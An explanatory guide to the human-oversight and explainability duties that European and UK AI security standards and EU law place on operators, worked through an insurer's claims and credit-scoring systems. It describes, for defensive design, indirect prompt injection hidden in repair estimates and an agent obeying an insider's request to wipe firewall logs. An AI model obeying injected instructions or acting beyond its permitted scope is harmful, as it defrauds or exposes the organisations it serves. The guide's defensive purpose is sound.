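# Human oversight and explainability in AI security standards: what operators are expected to do

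## AI security standards and the operator's place in them

A security standard is a published list of measures for protecting a system, worded so that an organisation can adopt them and an outsider can check whether it did. AI security standards do this for systems built on machine-learning models. Much of their content is also found in ordinary IT security, such as controlling access, installing updates, keeping logs and planning for incidents. They also cover supervision, meaning whether people can follow what an AI system does, recognise a bad output and stop it before it does damage.

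The main European text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit body with over 900 member organisations. It is one of three bodies that the European Union officially recognises as European Standards Organisations (ETSI, 2026). The standard covers AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, but excludes academics who build systems only for research. ETSI calls an organisation that runs such a system a System Operator, or simply an operator.

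### What "shall" and "should" commit an organisation to

The ETSI standard consists of numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation has to meet before it can claim to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. Under provision 5.1.2-7, an operator that works with an outside provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. An operator that skips the assessment therefore fails to conform, but one that carries it out, learns that the provider ignores the standard and signs the contract anyway can still conform.

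Conforming is optional, since a standard creates no legal duty by itself. Its practical force probably comes most often from contracts. The provision just described gives operators a reason to ask their suppliers about the standard, and under provision 5.2.2-6 their agreements with cloud companies should support compliance too. A supplier may first learn of EN 304 223 from a customer's questionnaire. Public buyers can do the same on a larger scale. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), asks public bodies whether they wrote their security requirements into the procurement specification or left them until after they had picked a vendor. In Britain, some people wanted the government to promote its own AI security code through procurement. The UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) lists this among the less common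 suggestions and commits only to working with procurement colleagues.

Conformity also produces evidence. After an incident, customers and perhaps a court will want to know whether the operator took reasonable care, and assessments and test results against a recognised list are a better answer than a general assurance. The UK government made a version of this argument when respondents raised the cost of its code, saying that organisations would be able to demonstrate compliance and might win business by it. However, the British Standards Institution warns in its edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations", and there is no reason to think EN 304 223 is any different.

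Governments sometimes turn voluntary standards into law. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, Australia based its mandatory rules for smart devices, which take effect on 4 March 2026, on an older ETSI standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645. The UK may be moving in a similar direction on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said in October that they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. They have not settled the details.

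### From guidelines to a European Standard

The text originated in guidelines for secure AI system development, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. The UK's science and technology department built on these guidelines to draft a voluntary code with 12 principles. Its consultation on the draft ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted binding requirements immediately.

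The oversight provisions took their present form because of this consultation. The draft of Principle 4 concerned whether AI-specific risks informed decisions about user interactions. Some respondents misread it and others found it too burdensome, so the government rewrote it around human responsibility, adding a provision on outputs that people can assess and a requirement for cases where an organisation relies on human oversight as a safeguard. The UK government reports that 84% of respondents supported Principle 4, but they were responding to the draft. The government tested the revised Code with close contacts in industry and across departments.

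The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was published on 31 January 2025 with 13 principles, including an added one on the end of a system's life. Several verbs changed before publication. Guidance for users on a system's limitations went from "should" to "shall", and the ability to restore a known good state went from "shall" to "should". The government's response says that the provision on continuous monitoring of infrastructure became a "shall", but the published provision, 3.4, uses "should", as does ETSI's version. Operators are therefore better off reading the provisions than relying on a summary.

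ETSI first published its version in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223), which reproduced the Code's provisions almost word for word. To make the text a European Standard, ETSI put it through a three-month approval procedure that ended with its adoption on 8 December 2025. National standards organisations reviewed and approved it, which ETSI believes strengthens its authority, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*.

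The provisions barely changed between ETSI's April edition and the December edition, EN 304 223, but operators no longer need to consult the outside documents it references in order to conform. The April edition listed 21 of these documents as necessary for applying the specification, including a 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and an Amazon white paper. EN 304 223 lists them as background reading.

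Because EN 304 223 is a European Standard, national standards bodies had until 31 March 2026 to announce it. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia published it early, on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). This process adds the standard to national catalogues but does not make it law.

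The UK promised to keep its Code aligned with ETSI's text, but so far it seems not to have done so. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a January notice from the technology trade association, an update was coming soon. In May 2026 the official page, the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed nothing later than the original publication. The delay matters little for most operators because the provisions match closely under different numbers. For example, provision 4.3 in the Code is 5.1.4-3 in the standard.

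ETSI sorts the 13 principles into five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 awareness of threats; 2 design for security; 3 threats and risk management; 4 human responsibility | 5.1.1 to 5.1.4 |
| Secure development | 5 assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing and evaluation | 5.2.1 to 5.2.5 |
| Secure deployment | 10 communication with End-users and Affected Entities | 5.3.1 |
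| Secure maintenance | 11 updates and patches; 12 monitoring | 5.4.1 to 5.4.2 |
| Secure end of life | 13 disposal of data and models | 5.5.1 |

Each provision's number gives its phase, its principle within that phase and its place under that principle. Provision 5.1.4-3 is the third provision under the fourth principle of the design phase, and 5.2.5-2 is the second under the fifth principle of the development phase, which is Principle 9. Despite the phase names, an operator that buys a finished system can still have duties under design and development. Provision 5.2.5-2, for instance, is a development provision that requires operators to test a system before they deploy it.

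### Who counts as an operator

An insurer that licenses a language model from a vendor, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own claims correspondence, and installs it to draft replies for its claims staff has two roles under ETSI's definitions. It is a Developer because it adapted the model, and ETSI defines a Developer as any business or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. It is also a System Operator, which is an organisation responsible for deploying an AI system within its infrastructure or for maintaining it. ETSI allows one organisation to hold several roles. If the insurer had installed the vendor's model unchanged, it would have been only a System Operator.

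As a Developer, the insurer must also keep an audit trail of the system's design (provision 5.2.4-1) and ensure that the system has undergone a security assessment before its staff receive it (5.2.5-1). For the claims letters, the insurer is also a Data Custodian, ETSI's term for whoever controls the permissions and integrity of the data a system depends on. It is less clear how much adaptation makes an operator a Developer. The definition sets no threshold for "adapting" and covers systems as well as models, so a company that writes its own instructions for a bought model and connects it to an internal document store could plausibly qualify.

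The claims staff are End-users, a group that includes employees and consumers who use the system. The policyholder who receives the letter is harder to classify. ETSI has a category of Affected Entities for those outside the system, but its definition, taken from the UK Code, describes them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on their output. Read literally, this leaves a claimant whose claim the insurer refuses based on the model's output in neither group. That is probably a drafting error. The UK government created the category partly for consumers who feel the effects of an AI system, and an operator would do well to follow that intention.

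ETSI's definition of an operator adds ongoing maintenance to the UK Code's, which mentions only deployment. A contractor that maintains another company's AI system but didn't install it is therefore an operator under EN 304 223 and arguably not under the Code. The EU AI Act, which is binding, uses the terms "deployer" and "provider" instead. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, and a provider develops one and places it on the market or puts it into service. ETSI notes that an operator can be a deployer, and can also become a provider if it changes the system.

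### Why security depends on someone reading the outputs

Human oversight is in a security standard because of the kinds of attack that AI systems face. In data poisoning, an attacker introduces malicious data into the training set. If someone slipped doctored letters into the insurer's archive before the fine-tuning, the model might learn to treat invoices from one repair shop as always valid, while the software continued to run normally. ETSI concedes in provision 5.2.4-2 that discovery of poisoned data, if it happens at all, is likely to happen after training.

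An adversarial attack targets the finished model with an input crafted to cause an error, such as a claim form with peculiar wording. Indirect prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a document or web page. For example, a repair estimate could contain an instruction to recommend payment in full, written in white text on a white background.

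In each of these cases, the attack shows up as a wrong output that may look ordinary. Access controls will often miss it because the claimant only sent a document through the usual channel. Somebody has to notice that the recommendation makes no sense, or that one shop's invoices always pass.

NCSC-IE presents the case of a government department of about 500 staff that introduces an AI assistant for drafting and document work. Before staff get access, they learn in training that the assistant processes everything in an uploaded file, including metadata, tracked changes and hidden text, and that files from outside may carry injected instructions. The department tells them to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected, which is hard to do when text is hidden. In the same training, it also tells them to verify outputs against authoritative sources, which looks like the stronger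 defence.

Reviewing outputs works better against some attacks than others. In model inversion, an attacker analyses a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about its training data. Each answer may look harmless and the pattern may be visible only across many queries, in which case an analyst with the logs is more likely to detect the attack than a reviewer with a single answer. Even against the other attacks, a reviewer needs some way to tell a sound output from a corrupted one, and explainability can help with this. The UK Code defined explainability as a system's ability to give people understandable insights into its decision-making. ETSI recommends explainable outputs but dropped the definition, so an operator has to look elsewhere for one.

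### The companion documents

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) is the first place to look. It began as the UK's implementation guide, which the government commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the consultancy Kainos. The guide suggests ways to meet each provision, using four running examples, and is intended for buyers of AI services as well as builders. Because it is a Technical Report, it sets no mandatory requirements of its own. ETSI wrote it for the April 2025 specification, but the provision numbers carry over to EN 304 223.

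A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 224, covers the transparency of AI processing and explicability, ETSI's word for explainability. The guide refers to it but EN 304 223 does not, so an operator who reads only the standard could easily miss it. EN 304 223 refers instead to TS 104 216, which covers how to assess a system against the provisions.

The Irish guidelines, published in 2026, are the most approachable of the set. NCSC-IE condensed material mainly from EN 304 223 into seven principles and phrased the details as questions a small public body can ask itself. One question is whether the organisation has named trained people with both the technical access and the authority to override the system. The guidelines are advisory, and NCSC-IE refers anyone who wants formal conformance to the ETSI standards.

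## Working out which oversight and explanation duties apply

An operator has two sets of rules to check. An organisation can choose to apply EN 304 223 to any AI system, whatever the system is for. The binding EU rules depend mostly on use, so an operator has few duties for a model that drafts letters but many for one that helps decide who gets credit.

### The five provisions of Principle 4

ETSI placed its provisions on human oversight under Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems". Only one of the five is a requirement.

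| Provision | Who | Force | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.4-1 | Developers and/or System Operators | Should | Build in and maintain capabilities that enable human oversight |
| 5.1.4-2 | Developers | Should | Make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for |
| 5.1.4-3 | Developers and/or System Operators | Shall, where human oversight is a risk control | Design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through oversight |
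| 5.1.4-4 | Developers | Should | Verify that the system contains the security controls the Data Custodian specified |
| 5.1.4-5 | Developers and System Operators | Should | Make End-users aware of prohibited uses |

The requirement in 5.1.4-3 applies only where human oversight is a risk control, meaning a measure the organisation relies on to reduce an identified risk. Operators determine whether it is one when they decide how to treat their risks. Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, they shall apply controls to the risks they have found, taking into account cost and their own tolerance for risk. Suppose the insurer from the previous section identifies hidden instructions in repair estimates as a risk. If it has a claims handler read every draft before it goes out, it is relying on human oversight and 5.1.4-3 applies. If it instead strips hidden text from every incoming document and lists no human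 check, 5.1.4-3 does not apply.

An operator could therefore conform to EN 304 223 with no human oversight, since 5.1.4-1 is only a recommendation. But the operator would still have to show what reduces the risk instead, and for errors in free text there is often no good substitute for a human reader. Operators seem more likely to commit to too much oversight than too little. It is easy to write "human review" next to a dozen risks, but each entry creates a duty to build that review and verify that it works.

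Those duties concern technical measures, so a policy telling staff to check the drafts would not be enough alone. ETSI's "and/or" leaves open whether the Developer or the operator implements these measures. An operator that buys a finished system should settle this in the contract, because otherwise it may rely on a review step nobody has built.

Explainability appears only in 5.1.4-2, in brackets, as one example of how a Developer might make outputs easy to assess. Developers can follow the recommendation in other ways. For example, a drafting assistant could show the relevant policy clause beside each sentence of a letter, so the claims handler can check one against the other even if nobody can explain why the model chose those words. ETSI addresses this provision to Developers alone, so an operator that installs a model unchanged has no explainability recommendation to follow. Its own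 staff will still have to assess the outputs, so when it buys a model, its best option is probably to ask for outputs that are easy to assess.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Most oversight duties in the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or help keep safe, a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A provider can avoid the classification by documenting that its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, unless the system profiles individuals, as credit scoring does.

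Most of the design work falls to providers. Under Article 14, which the European Commission publishes in a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
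- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

ETSI addresses similar duties in one general recommendation, 5.1.4-1. The legal duty also lacks the condition in 5.1.4-3, so a provider that trusts its other safeguards must still ensure that people can oversee a high-risk system. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 14, providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, where two competent people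 must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive that rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

The Act requires less explanation than its reputation suggests. Under Article 13, as the European Commission presents it, a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its own outputs only "where applicable". A provider could plausibly comply even if nobody can follow the model's inner workings, provided that deployers know what a score means and how often it is wrong.

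Article 15 is closest in subject to EN 304 223. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The passage on AI-specific attacks, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to take measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Developers and operators that follow ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, will have done some of the same work.

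Article 26 of the European Commission's text sets separate duties for deployers. They must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the easiest of these to neglect. An employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the system's score cannot do the job Article 14 describes, however well they understand the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people it is being used.

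Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records they must already keep under that law. A deployer of a credit-scoring system must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Since July 2026 the European Union has let deployers reuse the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment for this.

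### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later. Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex I. EU lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

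Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the EU market or in service before its start date, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only once the design changes significantly. Under the recitals, the date that counts is that of the first unit of a given type and model. An insurer could therefore buy a scoring product in 2028 and find it exempt because the vendor sold an identical one in 2026. It is unclear how this works for a model that its vendor retrains every few months, so a cautious operator would ask the vendor for the date of first sale and a list of design changes since. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

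The AI literacy and transparency duties already apply outside the high-risk category. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty and added that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of literacy. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include marking AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output.

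### What a person can ask about a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already imposes explanation duties on credit scoring. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

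The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

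The information CK received was also misleading. According to the Advocate General's opinion, published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Austrian court observed that this information implied a particularly high credit rating. The profile Dun & Bradstreet had actually generated rated her as unable to afford even €10 a month.

The court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

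The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible for the processing must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a refused customer might learn that the score would have passed with two fewer missed payments. The judgment, as quoted on the blog datenschutz notizen, requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

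An organisation cannot refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An operator that buys its scores therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply this information for individual decisions, including in a dispute.

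A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person is involved in the process. The EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Having an employee confirm every score is therefore a weak safeguard, both legally and in practice.

Where people make the decision and use a score as one input, Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer about the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies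 only where other EU law does not already provide it, so GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals.

The Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. The right to an explanation therefore probably has no practical effect before then. An operator that already prepares explanations to the GDPR standard faces little risk if this reading is wrong.

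### Whether following a standard proves compliance

EN 304 223 gives no legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act, despite its "European Standard" label. Harmonised standards give that presumption once the Commission publishes their references in the Official Journal. European standards organisations develop them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. ETSI lists the AI Act among the background reading for EN 304 223, but the standard lacks the annex that harmonised standards normally include to match their provisions to the articles of the law.

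CEN and CENELEC, the other two European Standards Organisations, have been preparing the standards meant for this purpose. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. Neither was ready for the original deadline of August 2026. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers also told the Commission to request further standards that would let a company satisfy the AI Act and product-safety law together. Until the Commission publishes the references, providers have to show article by article that they comply.

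The Omnibus made one shortcut for security more visible. A high-risk system counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, and meets that law's essential requirements. This applies only to what the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, and it doesn't satisfy the oversight requirements in Article 14.

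International texts have no such legal effect in the EU. ISO/IEC 42105 is a project to develop guidance on human oversight of AI systems, and guidance contains no requirements to certify against. In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a preliminary draft of its voluntary Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Organisations choose which outcomes to prioritise. Both texts may help operators design their controls, but operators cannot rely on either to settle a dispute with a European regulator.

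### One operator, two systems

Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and follows EN 304 223. Besides its drafting assistant, it has bought a system that scores customers' creditworthiness, and it uses the scores to decide who may pay an annual premium in monthly instalments. It uses the system unchanged, and the system is too new to qualify for the exemption for older systems.

| Source | Drafting assistant | Credit-scoring system |
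|---|---|---|
| ETSI 5.1.4-1, oversight capabilities | Recommended | Recommended |
| ETSI 5.1.4-2, assessable outputs | Recommended, as the insurer is also a Developer | Recommended to the vendor only |
| ETSI 5.1.4-3, technical measures for oversight | Required if the insurer relies on staff review to reduce a risk | Required if the insurer relies on staff review to reduce a risk |
| ETSI 5.1.4-5, prohibited uses | Recommended | Recommended |
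| AI Act Article 4, AI literacy | Binding now | Binding now |
| AI Act Article 50, transparency | Marking duty may bind the insurer now, if it counts as the provider | Little relevance to a numerical score |
| AI Act Articles 13 to 15 | Do not apply | Bind the vendor from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 26 | Does not apply | Binds the insurer from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86, explanation | Does not apply | Binds the insurer, probably from 2 December 2027 |
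| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Relevant only if the assistant in effect decides claims without a person | Binding now if the score in effect decides |

The two systems are similar under EN 304 223 because ETSI's provisions depend on who adapted the model and which controls the insurer relies on. Nearly all the difference between them comes from the law. If the insurer has limited time, it should start with explanations for refused instalment customers, because that duty already applies and meeting it depends on information that perhaps only the vendor has.

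The classification can also change when an operator puts an existing system to a new use. If the insurer began using the drafting assistant to judge which customers could afford instalments, that would be a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 of the AI Act would make the insurer the provider, with the full set of design duties. The original provider would normally have to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and technical access. Under the amended article, however, it does not have to do so if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. ETSI's recommendation to tell staff about prohibited uses could prevent such a change of use.

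## Deciding during design where people must be able to intervene

ETSI recommends that organisations build in human oversight while they design a system, but EN 304 223 has no procedure for deciding where a person should be able to intervene. An operator can put one together from the standard's design provisions by documenting the system's purpose, listing what it can do in other systems, modelling the threats, and then choosing a form of control for each action. The standard requires the first three steps and leaves the choice of control to the operator.

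Suppose the insurer wants to turn its drafting assistant into a claims assistant that can also book damage assessors and pay repair shops.

### Documenting the need before building

Under provision 5.1.2-1, an operator or Developer that is deciding whether to create an AI system shall carry out a thorough assessment and document the business requirement or problem, the associated security risks and how it would mitigate them. The word "create" may not cover buying a finished product, but a buyer gains little by arguing that it doesn't, because provision 5.1.2-4 requires a risk assessment for external components anyway.

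The assessment may show that the organisation doesn't need AI. ETSI's guide suggests that a company wanting only simple summaries consider a task-specific algorithm instead of a large language model, and that a fraud team needing transparent decisions use a simpler model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, adds that organisations could reduce or eliminate low-value processes. If many of the insurer's letters are reminders to return a form that nobody reads, the insurer should probably stop asking for the form.

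A written need also shows how much authority the system requires. If the insurer's problem is slow replies, the assistant has to draft replies but doesn't have to pay anyone. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, gives a good example. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%. A 30-day warning gives engineers plenty of time to decide what to do, so the system doesn't need to shut anything down itself. The company also requires false alarms to be rare and to come with context, which limits the supervisors' workload before anyone has picked a product.

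### Listing what the system can do elsewhere

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to give an AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission. ETSI's guide suggests listing all the proposed integrations with their permissions and asking a security specialist how they could use that access to harm the organisation. In effect, the specialist imagines that an attacker controls the system. This is a reasonable assumption for a system that reads documents from strangers, since a successful prompt injection can come close to giving an attacker that control.

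ETSI also wants the assessment to cover all possible states of the model, including unintended ones, and what would happen if the system used its integrations in the wrong order. For example, the claims assistant might pay for a repair before the assessor has seen the car. The UK guide that ETSI built on, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, calls this kind of problem "excessive agency", which it defines as a system's capability to make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope.

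ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. The organisation gives the agent broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A reviewer might have spotted the odd request, but an agent without write access to the logs could not have changed them.

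Operators should therefore cut the system's permissions before they design any oversight, because nobody has to supervise an action it cannot take. Permissions can often be split as well. For example, the insurer could let the assistant prepare a payment but allow only a claims handler's account to release it.

Checking an agent's permissions once at launch isn't enough. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Later, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

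### Modelling the threats

Provision 5.1.3-1 also requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems. For oversight, the useful questions are who can influence what the system reads before it acts, and what they would gain. Payments are highly exposed because repair shops write the invoices and receive the money. A shop gains much less from an unnecessary visit by an assessor.

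How much risk an attack poses depends on what the system is used for. In ETSI's guide, a company rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk when its chatbot helps with recruitment and a low one when the chatbot summarises internal documents. The guide also recommends modelling attacks on functions that the operator doesn't use. If the insurer's model can read images but the assistant only needs text, the insurer should still consider what someone could do by sending it a picture.

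Operators have to repeat the threat modelling when they add or change a setting (5.1.3-1.1). Raising the assistant's payment ceiling from €500 to €5,000 would count, even though the change may take only seconds. ETSI suggests that organisations require a completed threat model before they approve deployment. They can also agree on the controls at that point.

### Choosing a control for each action

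An operator has roughly four options for each action:

- **Manual release:** the action takes effect only after a person approves it.
- **Override:** the action takes effect at once, and a person can cancel or reverse it.
- **Monitoring only:** nobody checks individual actions, but staff watch for patterns and can switch the function off.
- **No automation:** the system cannot take the action, so a person does it.

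ETSI's guide applies manual release and override to a chatbot that is gaining new functions. The chatbot can schedule appointments and order office supplies on its own because the impact is low to moderate, and staff can cancel either. It can also offer customers personalised packages. These carry high reputational and legal risks, so an employee reviews and approves each one first.

ETSI explains this choice by impact alone, but an override also works only if somebody can notice the mistake and act before the damage becomes permanent. There are days to cancel a wrong appointment for next Tuesday, but an instant bank transfer goes through in seconds, so a cancel button for it would be nearly useless.

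The volume of cases limits how many an operator can release manually. If the insurer receives 400 invoices a day and each takes three minutes to check, that is 20 hours of work, or about three full-time employees. One employee could not properly check every invoice, even if the design requires manual release.

It makes sense to judge an action exposed to outside input by the worst result an attacker could get from it, rather than by its average result. If the assistant misreads one invoice in a thousand by accident, the losses will be small and scattered. But a fraudster who finds wording that it misreads every time will keep using that wording and ask for as much as the system will pay.

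The table applies these considerations to the insurer. The entries for appointments and packages follow ETSI's example.

| Action | Control | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Book a visit from a damage assessor | Override | Low harm, and staff have days to cancel. A daily cap limits the damage if someone triggers hundreds of bookings |
| Offer a customer a personalised package | Manual release | High legal and reputational risk, and an offer is hard to withdraw once the customer has accepted it |
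| Send an incoming claim to the right team | Monitoring only | High volume and low harm. The wrong team can simply pass the claim on |
| Pay a repair shop's invoice | Manual release | The shop supplies the input, and the insurer may never recover the money |
| Change the bank account for a payout | No automation | Fraudsters have a strong motive, and a false request can look exactly like a real one |
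| Lock a customer's online account after suspicious logins | Override | Seconds matter, and staff can unlock the account after checking the customer's identity |

Bank details are the least obvious case because manual release is less cautious than it looks. An employee who sees only a well-written request can't tell whether it came from the customer, so the insurer needs someone to call the customer on a number it already has. After that call, letting the assistant change the account number saves almost no work.

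Operators can also change the action so that a lighter control is enough. If the insurer holds payments until the following morning, staff have time to cancel them, and an override becomes realistic for small invoices. The insurer also needs a rule for when nobody responds to an approval request. If the request is for a payment, the money should not be sent. If it concerns a locked account, waiting indefinitely could keep a genuine customer locked out, so the request should probably go to a second employee after an hour or so.

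### Why oversight is harder to add later

One problem with launching first and adding controls only if something goes wrong is that the finished system may have no point at which it can stop. If the claims assistant sends payment orders straight to the bank, a person has no opportunity to hold one. To add that opportunity later, the insurer would have to build a queue and a review screen, and then change every program that expects an immediate answer.

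Missing logs are worse because nobody can recreate them. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions, and CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. If the assistant has been paying invoices through a claims handler's account, the insurer can't tell the assistant's payments from the handler's and doesn't know which to investigate.

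Some integrations also have effects that can't be undone. ETSI recommends in provision 5.2.1-3.1 that operators ensure they can restore a known good state, but restoring a database doesn't recall a letter or reverse a payment that has already been sent. Other systems may also depend on the output. In the procurement scenario, other agents had started to trust the compromised agent implicitly, so an operator that added an approval step there would also need to find out what those agents had already done with the compromised agent's results.

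Finally, an operator may have no one available to supervise the AI. If the insurer moved its invoice checkers to other jobs when it introduced the assistant, it has to find staff, give them authority and perhaps retrain them. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA also advises operators to specify in vendor contracts when they can disable AI features, and to retain control over doing so. Operators have the most leverage to negotiate these terms before they sign.

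### Agents that take many actions in sequence

An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and uses other software to carry them out. Having a person approve every step soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 40 steps per claim and handles 300 claims a day, it needs 12,000 approvals a day. At 20 seconds each, those approvals take about 67 hours.

Reviewers wouldn't learn much from most of these steps, either. Opening a customer's file, reading a web page and sending an email are all ordinary. Together, they leak data if the web page contains a hidden instruction and the email contains the file. A reviewer who sees only one step at a time may approve all three.

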